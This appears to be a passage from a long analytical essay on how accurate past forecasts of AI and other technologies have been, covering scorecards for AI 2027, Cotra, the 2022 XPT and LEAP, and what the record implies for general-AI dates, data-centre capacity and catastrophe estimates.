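Task length has two figures because the team's original chart contained an error. AI systems were behind the chart's line but on pace with a central forecast from the team's model.

Averaged by category, events moved at about 65% of the forecast pace. The average of the individual predictions was higher, at 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. This estimate isn't strictly comparable with the earlier one, because the team had dropped its mid-2025 benchmark predictions and its late-2025 computing predictions.

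The scenario's overall pace is weak evidence of bias. It places general AI in 2027 because that was its writers' single most likely year, but their median dates were later. This happens when forecasters think AI could arrive many years after the most likely year but only slightly before it. Events will then usually run behind a scenario built around that year. This problem affects every category, so the differences between categories are more informative.

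Those differences were large in February, but some didn't last. The research speed-up is the factor by which AI accelerates the development of better AI software. It scored only 0.17, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that the speed-up had grown at about the expected rate from this lower starting point.

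In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reversed the result. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

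METR is uncertain about its estimate and wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the central figure is right, the team overestimated the research speed-up in April 2025 and underestimated it in August 2026.

Cotra's scorecard for 2025 shows a clearer split between benchmarks and revenue. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024 and graded them on Planned Obsolescence a year later. Her forecasts were too high on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced o3 about a week after she answered. She forecast revenue of $17 billion, which was 0.84 doublings below the outcome. About half of that gap came from the survey's outdated starting figure.

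Cotra noted that this was the reverse of the conventional wisdom that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate AI's usefulness in the real world. The median survey response was also too low on revenue, but it was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others. Cotra's low revenue forecast adds little independent evidence, because she answered the same survey with the same starting figures.

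Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, covers a longer period. He wrote it in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Nardo (2026) sorted the scenario's claims by subject in *Forecasting alpha is running out* and found that the technical ones were mostly accurate and the political and cultural ones mostly were not.

- Kokotajlo was right that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then work as agents. He also forecast that the largest training run of 2024 would take about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Nardo counts as correct.
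- He was wrong that AI propaganda would surge, that the internet would split into separate ideological versions, and that AI would sort people into bubbles through censorship and personalised feeds. He also says he was probably wrong about AI persuasion changing people's political views.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the 2021 scenario as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, is not a neutral judge, since he helped write *AI 2027*. Nardo gives no scoring rule, and a claim such as "2026 is the age of the AI assistant" would be hard to mark wrong. Still, in all the misses on politics and culture, Kokotajlo expected AI to change them more than it had by 2026.

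The other two scorecards contain similar errors. Cotra's forecast of public concern about AI was somewhat too high. Public concern was also the source of the largest error in the August grading of *AI 2027*, although the team thinks AI has become much more prominent than its chosen survey suggests. *AI 2027* also forecast that China's government would centralise the country's AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

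In all three scorecards, forecasters overestimated how fast the public or governments would react to AI. This is the most consistent pattern in the scorecards, and it lasted longer than the split between benchmarks and revenue. But the three aren't independent, because Kokotajlo was involved in two of them and all the forecasters expected unusually fast AI progress. People who expect fast progress may also expect a strong reaction to it.

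### Climate technology and older forecasts

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a better test because its participants forecast both AI and climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these results. The four AI outcomes are the scores reached on the MATH, MMLU and QuALITY benchmarks, and an AI winning Olympiad gold.

| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
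|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to four AI outcomes | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
| Cost of green hydrogen in 2024, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air in 2024, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups expected too little from AI and too much from the climate technologies. The superforecasters' forecasts were 0.7 doublings too low for the cost of hydrogen and 5 doublings too high for carbon capture. The experts' forecasts were off in the same directions, by 1.1 and 5.9 doublings.

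The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about all of these technologies, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. In this tournament, the direction of error depended on the technology, and the type of forecaster affected only its size. Overall, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

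The AI and climate experts may have been different people, so the superforecasters provide a better comparison. But that comparison covers only two climate technologies, and general progress in language models affected all four AI outcomes.

Forecasters can underestimate progress in hardware as well as software, as they did with solar power. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. The actual fall was about 15% a year. Over ten years, the average projection would have left costs at 77% of their starting level, almost four times the actual level of about 20%.

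Solar panels and hydrogen plants are both hardware, and both need factories, investment and permits. One difference is that solar manufacturers make huge numbers of nearly identical panels, so they have many chances to improve. Another is that by 2010 solar costs already had a long record of steady decline. The modellers would have done much better if they had given that trend more weight.

The accuracy of older technology forecasts also varied by field. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. A small panel judged that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed the difference to long, steady trends in the technologies behind computing.

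This supports the idea that some fields are easier to forecast. But Kahn and Wiener listed only things they expected to happen, so their list can show where they were too early but can't show underestimates, such as inventions they didn't foresee.

*An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) did look at the direction of error. Events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later, so the forecasts had no general bias towards optimism or pessimism. Of the nine features of a forecast that the researchers tested, only its method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts did better than long-range ones. Forecasts of computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the researchers couldn't explain why.

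The State of AI Report allows another comparison across topics with roughly the same forecasters. They graded 59 of their own one-year predictions from 2018 to 2024, giving half credit for partly correct ones. They scored 75% on industry, 63% on research, 44% on hardware, and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. They say their misses were more often about timing than direction. One miss in timing was their 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year.

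The differences between topics may be due to chance. Seven of the ten industry predictions were fully correct, compared with two of the eight on investment and geopolitics. If topic made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time. The true probability is higher because these two topics had the best and worst results of the nine.

### Who made the forecasts

In October 2026, Todd checked several groups' forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress. He started with his own forecasts, from a March 2025 article and from LEAP, and compared his LEAP answers with those of the other participants. He also used a survey of AI researchers, public statements by company heads, and *AI 2027*. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company heads had been slightly too optimistic.

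His choice of forecasts makes him more likely to find under-forecasts. Most of the numbers he gives are for benchmarks, coding tasks, mathematics and revenue, which mostly exceeded forecasts during those 18 months. A similar comparison using driverless cars or laboratory work would probably have favoured the more cautious groups, as the climate questions did in the 2022 tournament.

Company heads also weren't optimistic about everything. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly told investors to expect less revenue for 2026 than superforecasters forecast, and both estimates were too low. Car company heads missed by many years on driverless cars, while AI company heads were typically up to a year late. Someone who knew only that a forecast came from a company head couldn't have predicted the direction or size of its error.

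The forecasts of experts and superforecasters also overlap considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030 on LEAP's question about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The institute had described the panel's median forecasts as low, so the most optimistic superforecasters were well above a typical AI expert, even though superforecasters as a group were more cautious.

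### Distance, period and choice of questions

How far ahead people forecast seems to affect the size of their errors more than their direction. The chip industry forecast clock speeds and transistor counts over the same 15 years but got only one of them badly wrong. AI Digest respondents' one-year forecasts were too low for revenue and too high for SWE-bench Verified.

The direction of error depends more on the period than on the kind of quantity. Cotra's forecasts were too high for most benchmarks in 2025 but probably too low for mathematics in 2026. Analysts overestimated American data centres' electricity use in 2007 and underestimated it in 2016. During 2025, the *AI 2027* team moved its dates for advanced AI later. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that they had underestimated how fast AI agents would improve at programming over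 the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would value more than all its human software engineers.

The kind of quantity can't easily explain these reversals, because the quantity stayed the same. Forecasters may have given too much weight to recent events. In 2007, electricity analysts projected that a period of fast growth would continue, just before growth slowed, and in 2016 they projected that a flat period would continue, just before growth sped up again. People who forecast AI benchmarks for 2025 had seen several years of unexpectedly high scores.

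The choice of questions can also produce a pattern by itself. The AI Forecast Ledger records what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five that had settled by September 2026, four had failed because the event did not happen in time. The failed predictions were that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Someone who read only this list would conclude that people overestimate AI, the opposite of what they would conclude from reading only Todd.

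The ledger's one success was a prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, which superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had thought very unlikely. Bold predictions attract attention whether or not they are typical of informed opinion. Survey questions have a different bias, because organisers prefer quantities with a clear measure, which AI companies tend to work hard to improve.

### Narrower rules

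The categories "benchmark" and "hardware" are too broad to predict the direction of error, since both include large overestimates and large underestimates. Several narrower rules predict it somewhat better.

Forecasts may tend to be too low for quantities that companies can easily measure and train their systems to improve. That would explain the large underestimates in mathematics. But forecasts for SWE-bench Verified should then have been too low as well, because tests can check each answer automatically and companies were competing for the top score. Respondents knew this, and their forecasts were too high. The pattern may therefore hold only until forecasters start to allow for it.

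The number of dependent steps explains why driverless taxis and brain emulation fell behind forecasts, but not why the 15-year forecast of transistor counts was close. Chipmakers depended on many suppliers, and some of the machines arrived years late, but manufacturers had other ways to print small features. A delayed step makes a forecast too optimistic only if it blocks everything after it.

Another possible distinction is between inputs, such as chips and spending, and outputs, such as test scores and revenue, but forecasts of inputs have a mixed record. Companies often plan their inputs years ahead, which should make them easier for outsiders to forecast. Cotra did well on spending and the price of computation, and *AI 2027* was mostly on pace for computing power. But superforecasters underestimated the cost of the largest training run, which is clearly an input, by about 3.5 doublings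 when forecasting only two years ahead.

Nardo prefers an explanation based on measured trends. Forecasters who took steady growth on a logarithmic chart seriously did well on AI capabilities, but no such chart exists for how voters or governments will respond. Albright's result for computing and the solar projections also support this explanation. Clock speed is the obvious exception, because it had one of the best-measured trends in technology until a physical limit ended it. ARC-AGI scores also had a measured trend, which was almost flat until o3. A trend is useful only while its causes continue, and chip engineers were better placed than most people to know that the causes of rising clock speeds were ending.

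A combination of the last three rules would fit more of the cases. Under the combined rule, forecasts would tend to be too high when progress depends on many people or on steps with no substitute, and close or too low when one company can keep improving a measured quantity by itself. But it is easy to find a rule that fits cases you have already seen. If the record amounts to eight independent cases, a rule that labels each one "too high" or "too low" at random has a 3.5% chance of getting at least seven right. Someone who tries 20 such rules has about a 50% chance of finding at least one that does that well.

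The rules therefore have to be tested on new cases. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030 and covers AI progress, green hydrogen, carbon capture, and the share of electricity from solar and wind power. If the combined rule is right, the AI forecasts should again be too low, and the hydrogen and carbon capture forecasts should be too high.

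## Applying the record to current capability and safety forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will replace skilled professionals now differ by more than 20 years. In spring 2026 the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave 2050 as their median year for general AI. In November the AI Futures Project forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Past errors help somewhat in judging forecasts of quantities that people measure regularly, such as data-centre capacity, but they can't show which of these two groups is right.

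### Four milestones and their dates

| Milestone | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| General AI (LEAP, spring 2026) | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mostly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if before 2100 |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project, April 2026) | An AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for programming | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
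| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project, November 2026) | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI | 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures Project, November 2026) | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

LEAP's definition of general AI also requires it to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that such AI will exist before 2100. If it does, the chance is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that condition, the chance by 2050 is 40%, and the median date is about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. Both figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

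The LEAP dates are also forecasts of opinion. The question resolves when more than half of the panel agrees that general AI exists, so respondents have to guess how strictly their colleagues will read the definition. The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar rule in the panel's first round and had to revise its report after readers objected that it had confused forecasts of the panel's opinion with forecasts of events. Commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* credit the blogger titotal with a full explanation of the error.

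The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that general AI exists, making him the question's only judge. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

The AI Futures Project builds its dates from explicit models, so readers can see what drives them. The simplest one uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. The AI Futures Project assumes that uplift minus 1 keeps doubling at a steady rate until AI qualifies as an automated coder. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20:

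(20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19, which is 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 months = 21 months

That gives a date of about May 2028. This date is sensitive to the starting value, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey, which would bring the date forward to September 2027. A METR study found uplift as low as 1.04, which would push it back to spring 2030. METR thinks its figure is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

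The team also used AI company revenue and METR's time horizons to estimate when the automated coder would arrive, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choices.

In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast dates sharply earlier. The biggest single reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was making progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team's full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was contributing.

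Differences in definition explain only part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. Replacing AI researchers means automating one occupation, while LEAP's definition of general AI covers every occupation that is mostly non-physical. But top-expert-dominating AI requires more skill than LEAP's definition, and the AI Futures forecasters still give it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. They assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which LEAP's panellists weren't asked to assume. The panellists also answered before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof and before METR published its November results, so they might give earlier dates now.

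### Time horizons and economic effects

The median expert in LEAP expects AI to reach an 80% time horizon of 8 hours by 2030. By a rough conversion from METR's November results, the best public models are already at about 5 hours. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach 8 hours in early 2027, about three years earlier. Unless the conversion is badly wrong, the 2030 forecast looks too late.

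The same panel expects gradual economic change. In late 2025, the median expert forecast that people with up to a year's experience would make up about 7% of new hires at the top 15 technology companies through 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That is close to the current share and about half the 15% share in 2019 and 2023. The median expert also gave an even chance that, by the end of 2032, three companies will each have no more than five employees and be worth at least $10 billion.

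On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter to society about as much as electricity, and another 35% chance that it will matter more, about as much as agriculture or the rise of humans. Experts who answered the question in both 2025 and 2026 raised their average rating by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

### A correction to data-centre capacity

Forecasts of data-centre capacity are easier to correct than most of these forecasts because analysts have been forecasting data centres' electricity use since at least 2007. LEAP's experts forecast that the world's hyperscale data centres, which have capacities of about 100 megawatts or more, would total 92 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2030, up from 36 GW in 2024. That is growth of about 17% a year. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects between 62 and 108 GW.

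Three earlier forecasts are roughly comparable. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2007 forecast for 2011 was 0.65 doublings too high. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2016 forecast for 2020 was about 0.54 doublings too low, which assumes that electricity use grew at a steady rate between the laboratory's later estimates for 2018 and 2023. The IEA's central forecast for 2026 will be about 0.17 doublings too high if use keeps growing as it did in 2025.

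average error = (0.65 − 0.54 + 0.17) / 3 = 0.09 doublings too high

corrected forecast = 92 / 2^0.09 = 86 GW

The three errors have a standard deviation of 0.60 doublings, or a factor of about 1.5. One standard deviation either side of 86 GW gives a range of 57 to 131 GW, which is wider than the IEA's. Three errors are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and a standard 80% range that allows for this runs from about 35 GW, just below the capacity in 2024, to about 213 GW.

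The correction barely moves the central forecast, because the past errors nearly cancel. The correction also depends on which forecasts count as comparable. Adding the *Forbes* forecast that computers would use half the grid, which was about 3.3 doublings too high, would cut the corrected figure to 49 GW. That forecast was based on a badly wrong estimate of electricity use at the time, which is a good reason to leave it out, but someone who wanted a low answer could argue for including it. All four forecasts were for electricity use, which doesn't always rise at the same rate as capacity.

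### Learning the wrong lesson from 2022

Correcting forecasts for past errors does more damage when those errors all point one way and the next ones don't. In the 2021 contest, forecasts for June 2022 were too low by an average of 1.2 in log-odds (1.94 on the MATH benchmark and 0.47 on the MMLU exam). The table raises every benchmark forecast in the AI Digest survey for 2025 by 1.2 in log-odds and compares the corrected forecasts with the outcomes Epoch AI reports.

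| | Median forecast | Raised forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 62% | 84% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 83% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 96% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 69% | 40.7% |

The adjustment increases the average error across the four benchmarks from 0.54 to 0.94 in log-odds. It makes the Cybench forecast much more accurate, but it changes the OSWorld forecast from too low to too high by almost as much. It also increases the error on SWE-bench Verified from 7 percentage points to 15 and makes an almost perfect FrontierMath forecast much less accurate.

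The contest also covered video recognition and classifier robustness. Including the forecast errors on those two topics halves the correction to 0.59, which leaves the average miss for 2025 about the same as with no correction, whereas the larger correction increases it.

Todd's forecasts had been too low, so by the end of 2025 he had stopped compromising between the old trend and the faster recent one, and had begun to allow for how slowly benchmark scores rise at first. He says his forecasts were more accurate after that. Fixing a known cause of error is safer than adding a fixed amount to every forecast, because the fix has little effect when the cause is absent.

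The AI Futures forecasters have also tried to learn from their own record, with mixed success. An earlier model predicted a milestone similar to the automated coder for December 2028, while Eli Lifland's median was 2030. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, so he again set his dates later than the model's, though by less than before. Less than three months later, METR's report persuaded him that AI would probably reach a harder milestone, replacing researchers, in 2027. His co-author Brendan Halstead made a smaller adjustment in August, mainly reducing his confidence. He lowered the model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

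### Why general AI dates can't be corrected this way

No forecast of general AI has an outcome that everyone accepts, so any correction has to rely on forecast errors for other milestones. The XPT's domain experts expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in eight years, and it took three. Shortening LEAP's 24-year forecast in the same proportion would move general AI from 2050 to 2035. But in 2021 the driverless-vehicle industry thought robotaxis at scale were about five years away, and it still thought so in early 2025. If the expected date for general AI keeps getting later in the same way, adding a fixed number of years to the forecast won't be enough.

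To count as general AI under LEAP's definition, a system has to do well both at programming, where a computer can check the work, and at jobs such as managing staff, where nobody regularly measures AI's performance. Companies also have to offer it at a reasonable price. General AI arrives only when the last of these requirements is met. If a forecaster expects AI to qualify in programming by 2028 and in management by 2050, and it qualifies in programming two years early, general AI still arrives in 2050.

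The AI Futures forecasters think the requirements are more closely linked, because AI that can do AI research would speed up progress on everything else. If they are right, an early date for programming brings the other dates forward too. The links would be much weaker if the things still missing were ones AI research can't quickly supply, such as customers' trust or access to companies' records. This disagreement accounts for far more of the gap in dates than any error measured so far, and none of the forecasts that have resolved test it.

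Even in a well-measured field, forecasters have to judge how much ability a milestone requires. In early 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Kokotajlo and colleagues list this change among the reasons for their earlier dates. At his estimated doubling time of four months, it alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. A record of past time horizon forecasts could improve his estimate of the growth rate but not of the threshold.

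Small changes in how an event is defined can shift a forecast by more than any plausible correction for past errors. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave median dates almost 70 years apart for machines that could do every task and machines that could do every occupation. Nardo says that politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI develops, so forecasters' better record on technical trends may be less useful for later dates.

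### Estimates of catastrophe

LEAP asked its panel about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert's answers depend heavily on how fast AI progresses before 2030.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

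The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts the experts' overall estimate at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. It contrasts these figures with an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades.

A rough calculation shows how much a better capability forecast could change the experts' estimate. Ignoring anything between slow and rapid progress, a 25% chance of rapid progress reproduces the overall figure for 2050:

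0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%

Someone who thinks the experts underestimate progress might raise the chance of rapid progress to 75%, which would put the risk at 4%. Even certainty of rapid progress would put it at only 5%, a fifth of Amodei's figure for a much worse outcome. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous advanced AI would be, and past errors in forecasting test scores or revenue have almost no bearing on that.

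It is unclear whether people who forecast well over a few years also give better estimates of distant risks. In the XPT, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Neither people who think the risks are high nor people who think they are low can therefore claim that the tournament's better forecasters agree with them.

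Accuracy may still be relevant to judging risk despite this finding. Only some of the settled questions were about AI, and the tournament's groups differed little in overall accuracy, so a modest relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. The finding also doesn't support choosing a midpoint between high and low estimates, since it doesn't show that the truth lies between them.

AI forecasters raise the same problem. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. It adds that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to unusual questions, such as what would happen if some other event came first. Most questions about AI catastrophe are of that kind, and the Forecasting Research Institute has begun publishing catastrophe forecasts from a group of leading AI models.

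Forecasts of smaller disasters can be tested sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts thought that such an event, if it happens, has a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance of coming by 2035. Together these answers imply a chance of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

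### Early abilities and late protections

AI systems have gained some dangerous abilities sooner than forecasters expected, at least on hacking and virology tests, and protective measures may arrive later than planned. *AI 2027* forecast that by mid-2026 the leading AI company would be secure against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees. In August, the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level, though it said they may protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) better than they protect other things. It thought the scenario's account of coding automation in early 2026 had been very accurate.

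This is one outside judgement about two companies. The contest's forecast for classifier robustness was only slightly too high, so there is still little evidence that people systematically expect protections too soon. But small errors in forecasting abilities and safeguards matter because they can add up. Suppose a company expects a dangerous ability in 36 months and needs 24 months to build a safeguard, leaving 12 months to spare. If the ability comes six months early and the safeguard six months late, that margin is gone. If the standard deviation of the gap between the two dates is 15 months, the chance that the ability comes before the safeguard rises from 21% to 50%.

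The company could start work on the safeguard earlier, or refuse to release any model that has the ability until the safeguard works. A release rule doesn't depend on forecasting the date, but it needs a test that detects the ability. High test scores can overstate the practical danger, as the laboratory trial with novices suggests, so the company would sometimes hold back a harmless model. The rule also doesn't stop anyone from stealing the model before release.

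LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They also warn that China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself.

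One objection is that forecasts affect what people do. If a warning leads companies to build safeguards sooner, the harm may never happen, and the forecast will look too pessimistic. Some LEAP panellists gave low odds of a catastrophe on this scale because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Some thought Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model showed that models were already dangerous enough for governments to restrict AI releases soon, while others thought such voluntary restraint would make government restrictions unnecessary.

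A forecast of rapid progress can also speed progress up, if a company concludes that its rivals are close and spends more to stay ahead. Chipmakers responded similarly to their industry's roadmap, trying to reach its targets early. The outcome alone doesn't show how much of a forecast's error came from poor judgement and how much from people's reaction to the forecast.

Since August, the AI Futures Project has stated that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This keeps the forecast independent of how people respond to it, but makes it harder to score. If governments slow AI development in 2027 and no superhuman AI researcher arrives that year, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong. If a company delays for ordinary commercial reasons, the forecasters would have to decide whether that counts as a deliberate slowdown. They could avoid this ambiguity by stating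 now who would have to delay, and by how many months, to void the forecast.
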